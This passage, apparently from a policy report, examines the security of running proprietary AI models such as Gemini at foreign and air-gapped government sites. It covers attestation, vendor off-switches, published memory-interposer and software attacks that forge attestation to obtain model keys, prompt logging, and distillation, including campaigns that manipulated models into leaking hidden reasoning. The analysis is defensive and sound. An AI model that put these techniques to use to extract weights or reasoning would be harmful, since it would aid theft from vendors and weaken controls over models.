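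Google's public description of the connected server also leaves out who holds the key to the weights, how the GPUs prove their state, and which component carries out the shutdown. The shutdown component matters because a host that controls the surrounding software might block a shutdown order sent from outside the virtual machine. A virtual machine that shuts itself down when the signal fails would be harder to interfere with.

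### What replaces the link in an air-gapped building

An air-gapped site cannot send a heartbeat to Google. Google Cloud's product datasheet *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes the system as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Google checks the site's space, power and cooling before a hardware company delivers the equipment in finished racks. The system's own key management service runs on a cluster of three Thales hardware security modules and lets customers manage the keys that encrypt their stored data.

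Google has not published whether those modules also protect Gemini's weights. Its public documentation for the air-gapped product doesn't cover where the verifier for Gemini is, who controls the key to the weights, how long a site may run the model before it needs Google's permission again, or what happens when that time runs out. Google may settle these points in contracts or in documents that only customers receive. Outsiders can work out what any such system needs, but not how well Google has built it.

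The verifier has to be on the site's side of the air gap. It also needs reference measurements and certificate data that usually come over the network. Nvidia tells air-gapped customers to store the GPU reference data locally, but stored data goes out of date. If Intel or Nvidia revokes a certificate because someone has extracted a key from a chip, a local verifier will keep accepting that key until somebody brings in the updated revocation list. Whoever brings it works for the host or needs the host's permission to enter.

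The decryption key could reach the server in several ways. A local key manager could hold it permanently, which would let the site restart the model by itself after a power failure but would leave the key manager in the host's possession for the length of the contract. The vendor's own staff could operate the key manager inside the building. This is conceivable at the air-gapped sites that Google runs, but much less so at those where the customer has taken over operations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose keeping the key manager offline by default for especially risky models and connecting it only when a server has to decrypt the weights. On an air-gapped site, that could mean a vendor employee bringing the key each time the server starts. This would give the host the least to attack, but an electrical fault could stop the service for days.

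There is just as little public information about how long a licence lasts. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises Gemini with a single licence per server, which explains how the customer pays but not the licence's duration. The longest published figure for running without Google is 12 months, but it applies to a different product, the partner-operated cloud Google Cloud Dedicated.

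Any expiry date on a disconnected machine also needs a clock that the host can't turn back, which a vendor could build into tamper-resistant hardware. The vendor might also get an expiry date without designing one, since Nvidia's tests require attestation to fail when the verifier's stored certificate data has expired. A site with expired data could keep running the model but couldn't unlock it after a restart. This also requires the verifier to know the correct date.

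### Updates that the host carries in

Updates are the clearest example of what a vendor loses without a connection. Google manages the software on the connected server. For air-gapped sites, Google Cloud tells customers to check what they have downloaded and carried in against a checksum, a fingerprint of the file. This protects customers from a damaged download but doesn't make them install the update.

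Each patch also requires new approvals. Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires new reference values after a change to the firmware, the host's operating system or the virtual machine's image, because the measurements change with the software. An air-gapped site needs the patch and the new reference values together. If the values arrive late, the patched machine fails attestation and can't get its key. This risk gives operators a reason to delay patching.

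A host that wants the weights has a reason to delay updating the image. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that lets an operator read the memory of last year's image. The vendor fixes the flaw in this year's image, but the old image still has a valid measurement, and a key manager whose policy still allows it will release the key to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack ("enclave" is another word for a TEE). The defence is to remove the old image from the policy immediately. Nvidia instructs operators in its change rules to keep the old measurements so that they can return to an earlier version if an update fails. This is sensible engineering, but it is dangerous if the key manager still accepts those measurements.

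If the server is connected, the vendor can refuse to renew its approval until the customer installs the patch. If the server is air-gapped, the vendor can give the customer a reason to install it, for example by encrypting each new model so that only a patched system can unlock it. A government that wanted the latest Gemini would then have to accept the security fixes too. This would protect the new weights, but the old weights would still be on the site, along with the old software that can unlock them.

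### The appliance that forgets its model

One reseller, Cirrascale, has publicly described a stronger arrangement. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said the model exists only in volatile memory, so "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone". If someone tampers with the protected system, the machine turns itself off and records a marker. It then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google before it can run again.

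The claim about power is plausible for the readable weights. Ordinary working memory loses its contents when the power fails, and a confidential virtual machine decrypts the weights only into protected memory. But Driggers also says that customers who may never connect their machine to an outside network get new models by exchanging the server for another one. The replacement server is transported with its power off, so it has to arrive with an encrypted copy of the model on its disks and some means of unlocking it on site, or a technician has to bring both. For these customers, "gone" can only mean that the readable copy is gone.

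For customers who can tolerate a short connection, another arrangement suits Google better. Driggers says their appliance connects to Google over a private line to load a new model, then disconnects. Google could keep the key itself and release it only during that connection, so nothing on the site could unlock the weights afterwards, but the customer would have to reconnect after every power cut. Neither company has published whether the appliance works this way.

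The tamper marker is harder to assess. Driggers says it responds to "anything that is against confidential compute", but doesn't say which sensors or checks it uses. In Nvidia's reference design, a machine that fails a check doesn't get a key, and the operator can correct the fault and try again. So a permanent marker would have to come from something that Google, Dell or Cirrascale added. It would also protect only against tampering that the machine can detect. *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* (LaPan, 2026), the announcement on Cirrascale's own website, offers Gemini in fully air-gapped form but mentions neither the marker nor the loss of the model at power-off. Both claims rest on one executive's interview, given before the product had entered preview. VentureBeat concludes that even physical possession of the hardware gives no access to the weights, which is a stronger claim than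 Nvidia makes for its own chips.

### The off switch

If a vendor can stop a server in a foreign ministry, its own government can order it to do so. If the US government told Google to cut off a country, as it told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, Google would only have to end the heartbeat, and Gemini would stop on that country's connected servers about half an hour later. The country's data would remain intact, but its ownership of the buildings, data residency, local staff and customer-held encryption keys would not prevent the shutdown.

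The host can also shut off the model, because Nvidia's design lets the platform operator turn off the power or block the network. A government that distrusts what the model is doing can use this to stop it, but the ability doesn't help a government that needs the model to keep working.

The vendor and the customer are bargaining over how long a server can keep running after its last permission. Suppose that period is 90 days and the server renews its permission daily. Whenever the vendor cuts the customer off, the customer can keep using the server for about 90 more days, and the vendor cannot stop it. The published figures for Google's products differ widely, from 30 minutes for connected Gemini to 12 months for the partner-operated cloud.

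How much a vendor gives up by agreeing to a longer interval depends on whether it is worried about misuse or theft. The off switch is close to a complete remedy for misuse, such as a security service using the model against dissidents, so a year without it is a serious loss. The switch is less useful against theft than it seems, because a stolen copy on another machine can run without the heartbeat. It still helps before a theft, because it lets the vendor insist on patches and limits how long a host can work on a running machine unobserved.

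A government may not need a model that runs forever. Frontier models age quickly, and a year would give a ministry time to move its work to another supplier or to an open-weight model. The vendor's secret weights also lose value over that year. A fixed term of some months is therefore a more natural compromise than requiring renewal every 30 minutes or letting the model run disconnected indefinitely, provided that the site keeps receiving security patches. Those patches would probably be among the first things to stop in a political dispute serious enough for a cut-off.

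## What a host with physical possession of the machine can do

Chip makers design trusted execution environments to resist someone who controls a server's software, but they don't promise protection against someone who opens a running server and works on its circuits. Nvidia states that its design for running models on customers' premises does not protect against physical attack or side channels, which are leaks through a machine's behaviour, such as its timing or pattern of memory use. In October 2025 university researchers broke Intel's and AMD's protection with a cheap device attached to a server's memory. Intel said in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), named after the attack, that it still considered such attacks out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

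*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that memory encryption protects against someone who removes the memory modules and studies them elsewhere, because the modules contain only encrypted data. It isn't designed to protect against an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory chips while the machine is running.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's version of the confidential virtual machine, describes an odd assumption in AMD's design. In a commercial cloud, one company usually runs the server's software and houses the hardware. The design treats that company as an enemy when it runs the software but trusts it with the hardware. This is reasonable for a cloud company, which has a reputation to protect. At an air-gapped government site, it means trusting the ministry not to open the server.

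A host can work on the machine for months, buy identical servers to practise on, and explain an outage as an electrical fault, whereas a burglar in a commercial data centre has little time and has to avoid the staff. The host may even be able to start before the vendor arrives, since buyers of connected Gemini install the server themselves. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newest interposers. The ways it lists of getting such a device into a server include tampering during delivery or set-up and access compelled by law enforcement or governments.

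### The weakness in server memory encryption

A confidential server encrypts data on its way from the processor to the memory modules. In Intel's and AMD's current designs, the same data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this a major root cause of the physical attacks published in 2025.

Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address in encrypted memory. Someone watching the memory traffic can't read the word but can see when it changes and when it changes back. If they learn what the word was at any point, they can read every later value. Intel describes the attack as building a dictionary from ciphertext to readable text, and notes that it works on low-entropy data, which has few likely values.

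Such a dictionary works better against cryptographic keys than against a model's weights, which vary too much. Signing software often looks up values in a small table, and the key determines which values it picks. A watcher who recognises those values in the traffic can work out the key. A key is also tiny compared with a frontier model, and the right one may be enough to get the model.

Intel once had stronger memory encryption. SGX, its older technology for protecting a single program, originally ran on personal computers and changed the encryption with every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave this up to increase the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes on PCs to a terabyte on servers. TDX, Intel's newer technology for protecting whole virtual machines, also doesn't change the encryption with every write.

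The server designs also don't guarantee freshness. The processor can decrypt the data it reads from memory, but it can't check whether that data is the latest version. An attacker who can make the memory return old data can therefore make the processor use it without having to break the encryption.

### From a memory device to the model's key

Earlier research put the cost of equipment for tapping a server's memory at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue built such equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

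Two attacks on DDR4, an older type of memory, came a few weeks earlier. WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, recorded memory traffic to extract the key that signs SGX's attestation reports. The attack took 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, tampered with the traffic so that two addresses pointed to the same location in memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, notes that neither attack needed a software bug or an exotic laboratory.

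TEE.fail matters more for AI because it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key from an Intel machine that Intel's own service still rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign attestation reports for software running with no protection.

Chuang and colleagues then got past Nvidia's attestation without breaking a GPU, by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that this worked because Nvidia's reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine. The article names the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as the GPUs with this protection. One of the programs they ran this way was a chat interface for a language model. Its users would have believed that a TEE was protecting their conversations.

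A model owner could lose more than a user would, because the owner's key manager releases the decryption key to whatever machine the signed evidence describes. A host that can forge this evidence can describe a machine that doesn't exist and obtain the key itself. It could then decrypt the weights file the vendor delivered, without accessing the GPU's memory. Nobody has published a demonstration of this full attack against a proprietary model, but it follows from how key release works.

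The owner can make the forgery harder by accepting only processors it has registered. If Google's attestation service checks each processor's unique number, the host can't use a key taken from another machine. It would have to attack the registered server, which is in its building.

DDRop, an attack disclosed in September 2026, needs less equipment and does more. Its interposer drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker has prepared. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it is the first interposer that can tamper with DDR5 memory rather than only observe it. It also runs at full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which a careful operator might notice. De Meulemeester and colleagues say someone can install it in minutes and then carry out the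 whole attack in software.

Two of their results on Intel TDX bear directly on model weights:

- They switched another party's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original data. The victim kept running and its attestation didn't change. On an AI server, that memory could include the decryption key, or the weights on their way to the GPUs.
- They started a virtual machine of their own and made its attestation report show the measurement of a trusted one. A key manager that relied on this report would release its key to software the attacker had written. Registering the processor wouldn't help, because the report really does come from that processor.

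The debug-mode attack works only in TDX's default mode. Intel's stronger mode stops an attacker from altering another party's virtual machine this way, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge their own virtual machine's measurement. One of the nine researchers works at Google, so Google, which puts Gemini on customers' Intel servers, knew about the problem early.

### Attacks that need no device

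Some recent attacks on AMD processors use only software. Chip makers can't dismiss these as physical attacks, because TEEs are designed to resist hostile software. Possession of the machine still helps the host, because it can change the firmware, restart the server and try again as often as it likes.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack on Milan, the first generation of AMD's EPYC server processors to support SEV-SNP. Each chip contains a secret seed and derives its attestation key from that seed and its firmware version. This is meant to ensure that an attacker who breaks old firmware gets only that version's key and cannot impersonate an updated machine. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then found that AMD had blocked reads from the sensitive circuits but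 had not properly blocked writes to them, and they used this to recover the seed. Anyone who has the seed can forge an attestation report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released.

Because a GPU's protected mode relies on the processor's TEE, a forged AMD report undermines the GPU's protection too. A model owner can avoid this attack by refusing to release keys to Milan processors. Google's connected server isn't affected because it uses Intel's technology.

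Changing to a newer AMD chip may not be enough. *Mior* (2026), also disclosed in September, diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The processor passes its start-up checks even though important memory protections were never set up. The host's software can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's cache.

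It is harder to get chipmakers to fix side channels. TDXRay, for example, lets host software trace which parts of memory an Intel TDX machine is using. When the researchers shared their work with AMD, the company said in its notice *TDXRay* that the techniques were already known, documented and outside its threat model.

The table gives the equipment and the reach of the main attacks.

| Attack | Equipment | Hardware attacked | What the researchers obtained | Account by |
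|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, DDR4 | The key that signs SGX attestation | SecurityWeek |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Data from protected memory | KU Leuven |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel 5th Gen Xeon and AMD Zen 5, DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine | Chuang and colleagues |
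| Milan seed extraction (2026) | Software only | AMD EPYC Milan | The seed behind the chip's attestation keys | Shen and Qin |
| Mior (2026) | Software only | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory, and forged attestation | *Mior* |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Readable memory and forged attestation on TDX | De Meulemeester and colleagues |

The prices cover only the parts needed to copy a finished design. De Meulemeester and colleagues exclude research and assembly labour from their $159 figure, but they have published the circuit diagrams and firmware, which saves the next team most of that work.

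### Whether Google's server is on Intel's list

Intel's notice lists the 4th and 5th Gen Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms that TEE.fail affects. WireTap and Battering RAM apply to the 3rd Gen Xeon Scalable processors, which use DDR4.

Connected Gemini depends on an Intel certification service, so the server's confidential virtual machines must run on an Intel processor with TDX. Intel introduced TDX with the 4th Gen Xeon, so the server's processor generation is on the list unless it is newer than the Xeon 6. The server also uses H200 GPUs, a type whose attestation reports Chuang and colleagues could borrow.

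Someone with physical access to the server may still be unable to take Gemini, because Google may have added undisclosed checks, and Nvidia or Google may since have tied GPU reports to particular machines. But the weakness is in the underlying memory encryption, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't be fixed with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor already in use.

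### The GPU's own memory

While the model is running, its weights are in the GPU's memory most of the time. *CloakLM* reports that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control which programs may read this memory but leave its contents unencrypted, because decrypting the weights at every access would slow the model too much. Anyone who got past the access control, or tapped the memory directly, could read the weights.

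Tapping the H200's memory would be much harder than attaching a board to a memory module. The memory is stacked next to the processor inside one sealed package, so there is no socket where a board could be inserted. A laboratory would have to open the package and probe extremely fine connections while the chip kept running. A state with a semiconductor industry might attempt this, especially if it could ruin a few GPUs first, but nobody has published a successful attempt.

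Researchers have had more success with software. Rowhammer attacks access some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells, which an attacker can use to reach forbidden areas. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes GeForge, which took over a whole computer through an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card. Its developers said that the RTX 6000, a professional card, was also vulnerable. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses bit flips to gain control of a GPU's memory, and Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* quotes the researchers as saying they also showed that language-model weights could be leaked. In October, *PAGE404* (2026) described another way to break the isolation between users of a GPU, through the hardware that helps move memory pages.

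These attacks give reason to doubt the barriers inside GPUs in general, but a host would need to do more work before it could use them to steal a model from a Gemini server. The attacker has to run a program on the GPU. On a confidential server, the model's own virtual machine controls the GPUs, so the host would first need a flaw in the inference program or a way to tamper with the virtual machine. GeForge also targets GDDR, the memory in graphics cards, while the H200 uses a different kind of memory.

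### What nobody has shown in public

No researcher has publicly demonstrated stealing a frontier model's weights from a confidential server. The nearest result on a processor's TEE may be HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024 by observing ciphertext, according to a timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk. AMD has since introduced ciphertext hiding, which prevents the host's software from seeing even the encrypted memory. Asad and colleagues consider the channel closed on current AMD processors with the feature switched on, which is true for an attacker who has only software. But Chuang and colleagues reopened it with their interposer and took a signing key from a virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding.

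Researchers also ran the published attacks on their own machines, under conditions they chose. The TEE.fail equipment could watch only one memory channel at a time, so the team changed the operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel. A thief at a real site would face checks the vendor hasn't disclosed, and at a connected site would also have to avoid alerting the vendor.

The lack of a public case of a host extracting the weights is weak evidence that they are safe, because academic researchers don't have a Gemini server to take apart and a state that had succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet. Published results show that a small university team can forge the evidence that key release depends on. A capable intelligence service with the server in its own building and years to work on it could probably do at least as much. Whether it could then obtain the weights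 depends mostly on measures that vendors have not made public.

### Defences when the guards work for the host

Chip makers expect the building to provide physical security. Chuang and colleagues summarize Intel's and AMD's position as requiring users to trust their cloud provider. Relying on the building still offers some protection where an American company runs the site with its own staff, because the host state could send police into the server room but would struggle to install an interposer there secretly. Where a local company or a ministry runs the site, the host's side controls the guards, cameras and visitor log, and the vendor learns only what that side chooses to report.

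A server can be fitted with tamper-response sensors that erase its cryptographic keys if someone opens the case. This is the only physical defence discussed here that doesn't depend on the loyalty of anyone on site. Cirrascale's Gemini appliance may use such sensors for its tamper checks, the details of which are undisclosed.

The vendor would do better to use such sensors to detect the opening of the case than to look for odd behaviour, because a check at start-up can miss a device that misbehaves only later. In 2024, the BadRAM attack gave AMD processors false information about the layout of their memory, and AMD responded with a start-up check whose result appears in the attestation report. Battering RAM, by some of the same researchers, showed that the underlying hardware was still exposed. SecurityWeek describes the interposer used in that attack as able to stay inactive to avoid detection.

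The sensors also have to be active before the host gets the machine. A vendor that delivers a sealed server can arrange this, but one that lets the customer buy and install the server can't be sure what is already inside. Sealing the case also makes it harder to replace memory modules when they fail. If the host's technicians do the repairs, they need a way to open the case without erasing the keys. If the vendor sends its own technicians, the host has to let foreign visitors into a secure building each time a module fails.

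Ordinary attestation identifies the software on a machine but not the machine's location, so it can't prove that the machine is in a trusted data centre. This lets an attacker have a user verify a genuine server while diverting the connection to a compromised one, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

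Rezabek and colleagues try to supply the missing information about the machine's location. Their design, Proof of Cloud, requires a second signed statement, from a security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM), and checks that both statements come from the same physical machine. The data centre's owner certifies the TPM. They tested the design on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud, where it makes sense because attacking its own customers would damage Google's reputation.

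Rezabek and colleagues explicitly assume that the data centre is a disinterested third party with more to lose than to gain from cheating. This assumption does not fit a ministry that houses a frontier model, because the ministry has a stake in the model and no cloud business to lose. Even an accurate certificate would help the vendor very little, because it would confirm that the server is in the ministry's data centre, which the vendor already knows.

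A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Sakurai reports that its members can inspect machines in person, and that a new entry needs a majority vote. A host would find it harder to corrupt several independent organisations than to issue a false certificate. The register could therefore expose a host that secretly moved a server to a laboratory, but not one that brought the laboratory's equipment to the server.

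Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, is simpler. An organisation reads the unique number of each processor it manages and signs a certificate for it. Anyone who wants to rely on a machine checks that the number in its attestation report matches the certificate. This check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's test on Intel TDX. It defeats an attacker who has stolen an attestation key from some other machine, because the key remains linked to the processor it came from.

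Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. If the ministry signs the certificates, it is vouching for itself. Google could sign them instead, and could then revoke a suspect server immediately rather than wait for Intel. But a registered server with an interposer inside still has the right number and a valid certificate. Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, which certifies who physically owns a machine. For the connected Gemini server, it would correctly name the customer as the owner.

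A processor that encrypted the same data differently each time and rejected old data would resist the known interposers, no matter who employed the guards. Engineers know how to build one, since SGX on personal computers varied its encryption, but it is hard to do this for a terabyte of memory at an acceptable speed. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for such hardware, and Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to remain useful for the foreseeable future.

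Intel plans to drop SGX after its Diamond Rapids generation and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* mentions two additions: trusted input and output, and encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Trusted input and output protects traffic between the processor and devices such as GPUs, which would make it harder to pass off a distant GPU as a local one. The new encryption could protect a copied file of weights for longer. Neither addition by itself stops identical data from producing identical ciphertext in memory.

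In the meantime, a vendor can require TDX's stronger mode and refuse processors with known flaws, which blocks some of the published attacks. Blocking the rest requires new chips. A vendor can update the software on a server already installed in a foreign ministry, but to fix the memory encryption it will have to persuade the ministry to replace the processors.

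## What prompts, outputs and logs reveal, and to whom

A host can learn a lot from a model running in its territory without breaching the hardware's security. Every request leaves data behind, much of it outside the trusted execution environment (TEE). Some of this data reveals information about users to their own government or to the vendor. A rival can also train an imitation of the model on its answers.

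### The data a running model creates

Suppose an official asks Gemini to summarise a week of diplomatic cables. The ministry's application finds the cables in its files and adds them to the request. As the model processes the text, it stores intermediate values in memory to avoid reprocessing it for each new word. Other software records who sent the request, how long the answer took and whether anything failed.

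The table shows who can ordinarily read each kind of data if the TEE works as intended.

| Data | Inside the TEE? | Readers at a connected site | Readers at an air-gapped site | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | While the model is working on them | The customer, and Google if exported logs include them | The customer, and the site's operator if logs include them | Users' work and, in bulk, the model's abilities |
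| Retrieved documents | Only as part of a request | The customer | The customer | State papers, personal records |
| Cached intermediate values | Yes | Nobody | Nobody | Recent requests, and something of the model's architecture |
| Access records | No | The customer, and Google for records it hosts | The customer and the site's operator | Who used the model, and when |
| Error dumps | Depends on where the software writes them | Whoever gets the file | Whoever gets the file | Possibly prompts, weights or keys |
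| Performance figures | No, once exported | The customer and Google, which hosts them | The customer and the site's operator | How busy the ministry is, and how well the vendor's software runs |

The TEE protects prompts only if they are encrypted when they arrive. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a hosted service, Model Vault Encrypted, in which the user's computer encrypts each request so that it can be decrypted only with a key that never leaves the TEE. Neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read the request, though they can see when it arrives, how large it is and which model it is for. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a weaker arrangement that keeps the weights secret but lets the service provider read the prompts, because the provider decrypts requests on arrival and passes them to the TEE in readable form. A ministry that runs its own site may prefer this arrangement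 because its security staff can inspect what employees send.

Even when the TEE works as intended, the application can save every prompt and answer. Nvidia leaves logging to the customer and says its design doesn't prevent the application from logging prompts and answers. Such records can be very complete. *Google Cloud links Gemini Enterprise logs to BigQuery* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a set-up for one of Google's ordinary cloud products that stores prompts, answers, user activity and two kinds of audit record in separate tables.

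An engineer investigating a crash would like a memory dump, a copy of the program's memory, but on an inference server that copy contains the model's weights and users' prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that memory dumps can defeat the protection of an AI accelerator, and a trusted execution environment should disable debugging tools. The vendor therefore has much less information for diagnosing faults than it would have in its own data centre.

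### What a connected server reports to Google

Logging is always on for connected Gemini. Google Cloud lists the figures that the server exports to the customer's account in Google's cloud, including:

- successful and failed requests, and the number of unique users
- tokens per minute, and the number of tokens going in and out
- the delay before an answer starts, and the time taken for each further token
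- how often the server could reuse cached work, by project
- each GPU's temperature, power use and errors

None of these figures contains the text of a prompt. Google Cloud promises in its *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* that customers can keep all their data on their premises. This is consistent with the list if "data" means content. Google doesn't publish the fields in the accompanying log entries, so outsiders can't rule out that some entries contain more than these figures.

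Usage counts can be sensitive too. If the number of users at a foreign ministry triples late on a Sunday night, anyone who sees the figures can guess that something has happened. Google hosts these figures, so an American authority with the power to demand data from Google might be able to get them.

The host can also use these figures to learn about the model. How fast a server produces tokens depends partly on how many weights its GPUs have to read for each one. The host knows that the server has eight H200s and can clear it of other traffic. It can therefore estimate the model's size, and how efficiently Google's software runs it, better than a rival timing Gemini over the internet, who doesn't know what the hardware is or how many other people are using it. These estimates give hints about Google's methods but are worth much less than the software itself.

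At an air-gapped site, these figures can't reach Google's cloud. Google Cloud provides audit logs there of administrative activity and access to resources. Its *Audited components* page lists the AI platform, the hardware security module and the system that manages users' permissions. Somebody on site can read these records, and with Gemini that may be someone working for Google. Google Cloud's standard terms offer its generative models on air-gapped sites only where Google operates the system, although a government could negotiate different terms. Google describes continuous monitoring for security threats at the sites it operates, but doesn't mention checking what officials ask the model.

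### Who reads an official's questions

Officials have the least protection from their own employer. If an official asks the model whether a superior's order is legal, the ministry can read the question however good the TEE is, because it owns the laptop, runs the application and sets the logging policy. Even Cohere's design relies on the user's own computer being trustworthy. Citizens whose files go into the prompts are in a similar position, since local deployment keeps their records away from foreign companies but not from their own state.

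Governments also have reason to worry about the vendor. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Anthropic's Claude models. One customer, who Anthropic thought probably had ties to China's army, wanted an analysis of one person's movements from surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Another was working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry, and the requests exposed working credentials for a government database. These customers thought they were using Chinese models, but an American company received their data, studied it and published a description.

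### Distillation, or copying a model by asking it questions

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a weaker "student" model on them. Training adjusts the student's weights to make each successive word of the teacher's answers more probable. The student learns to answer in a similar way, though it never receives the teacher's weights and ends up with different ones. A host could do this by sending prompts to an on-site server and saving the answers, without an interposer or a stolen key.

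One server can produce a lot of training material. If it generates 10,000 tokens a second across all its users, it produces 864 million tokens a day and about 26 billion in 30 days. That rate is an assumption, because Google Cloud publishes the connected server's hardware but not its speed. At 2,000 tokens a second, the 30-day total would be about 5 billion.

AI companies usually measure distillation campaigns in exchanges, each a request and its answer, so comparing the server's output with a campaign also requires assuming an average answer length. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the server completes 864,000 exchanges a day. The other rows show the minimum numbers of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Chinese companies in its September report, and daily averages calculated from those minimums.

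| Source of exchanges | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | About 864,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | About 20,000 |
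| One on-site server (assumed rates) | 30 days | 26 million | 864,000 |

On these assumptions, a single server could match the rate of DeepSeek's campaign and about half of Alibaba's average rate, though Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The server would need less than three weeks to match the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed to three companies in February. Lawfare reports that Google gave an example that month of an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. The server could handle that many in under three hours.

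The comparison is rough because coding sessions can run to many thousands of tokens, and at 5,000 tokens an exchange the server would process only about 173,000 exchanges a day. Some of the exchanges Anthropic counted also had other purposes, such as grading another model's work. But a host may not need as many exchanges as these companies collected, because Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer.

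A host that distilled the model on today's connected server would be training on the outputs of an old model. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model Google offers on that server, among those Moonshot has already distilled. The risk would be greater with a model that the public can't use. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models, and installing such a model in a foreign ministry would give the host a chance to distill it that outsiders have so far lacked.

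#### What the copy keeps and loses

A distilled copy can acquire much of the teacher's skill at reasoning, coding and using tools. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House official Michael Kratsios said such copies "appear to match" American models at a fraction of the cost. It is hard to tell how much of a student's ability comes from the teacher, because the companies also train their models in other ways. To distill a model, the host needs a reasonably good student, which could be an open-weight model, and chips to train it on. A single inference server might not be enough. A thief with the weights would need neither a student nor training chips, and would get the model's full abilities.

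The copy is likely to lose the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says its protections against misuse don't carry over to a distilled model, but dangerous abilities can. It found that a distilled model could become more useful for biological or cyber attacks even when the collected exchanges contained little about either subject, because general reasoning ability improves performance at almost everything.

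#### Hidden reasoning

Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and vendors hide this reasoning because it makes better training material than the answer alone. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published by OpenAI, describes an operation that began in July 2026 and manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing the hidden text. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports on a later OpenAI test in which student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. OpenAI also found that attackers could extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

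Vendors make such improvements by watching what attackers try. Anthropic caught one company sending more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the company then used those that worked in a larger campaign. On an air-gapped server, a host could test techniques this way as often as it liked without the vendor learning which ones worked. The defences would stay the same until the next update.

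A model's probabilities for every possible next token are also valuable, because they show the student how the teacher ranked the alternatives. LawAI distinguishes these probabilities and full reasoning from the ordinary answers that anyone with an account can get. A vendor should therefore ensure that its on-site software never outputs the probabilities, even in troubleshooting logs.

### What the vendor can no longer detect

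Google uses automated classifiers to look for abuse in its public cloud. If they find something suspicious, Google may log the customer's prompts to investigate. Google could install the same classifiers on a server abroad, but sending suspicious prompts to Google would defeat the purpose of keeping data on site.

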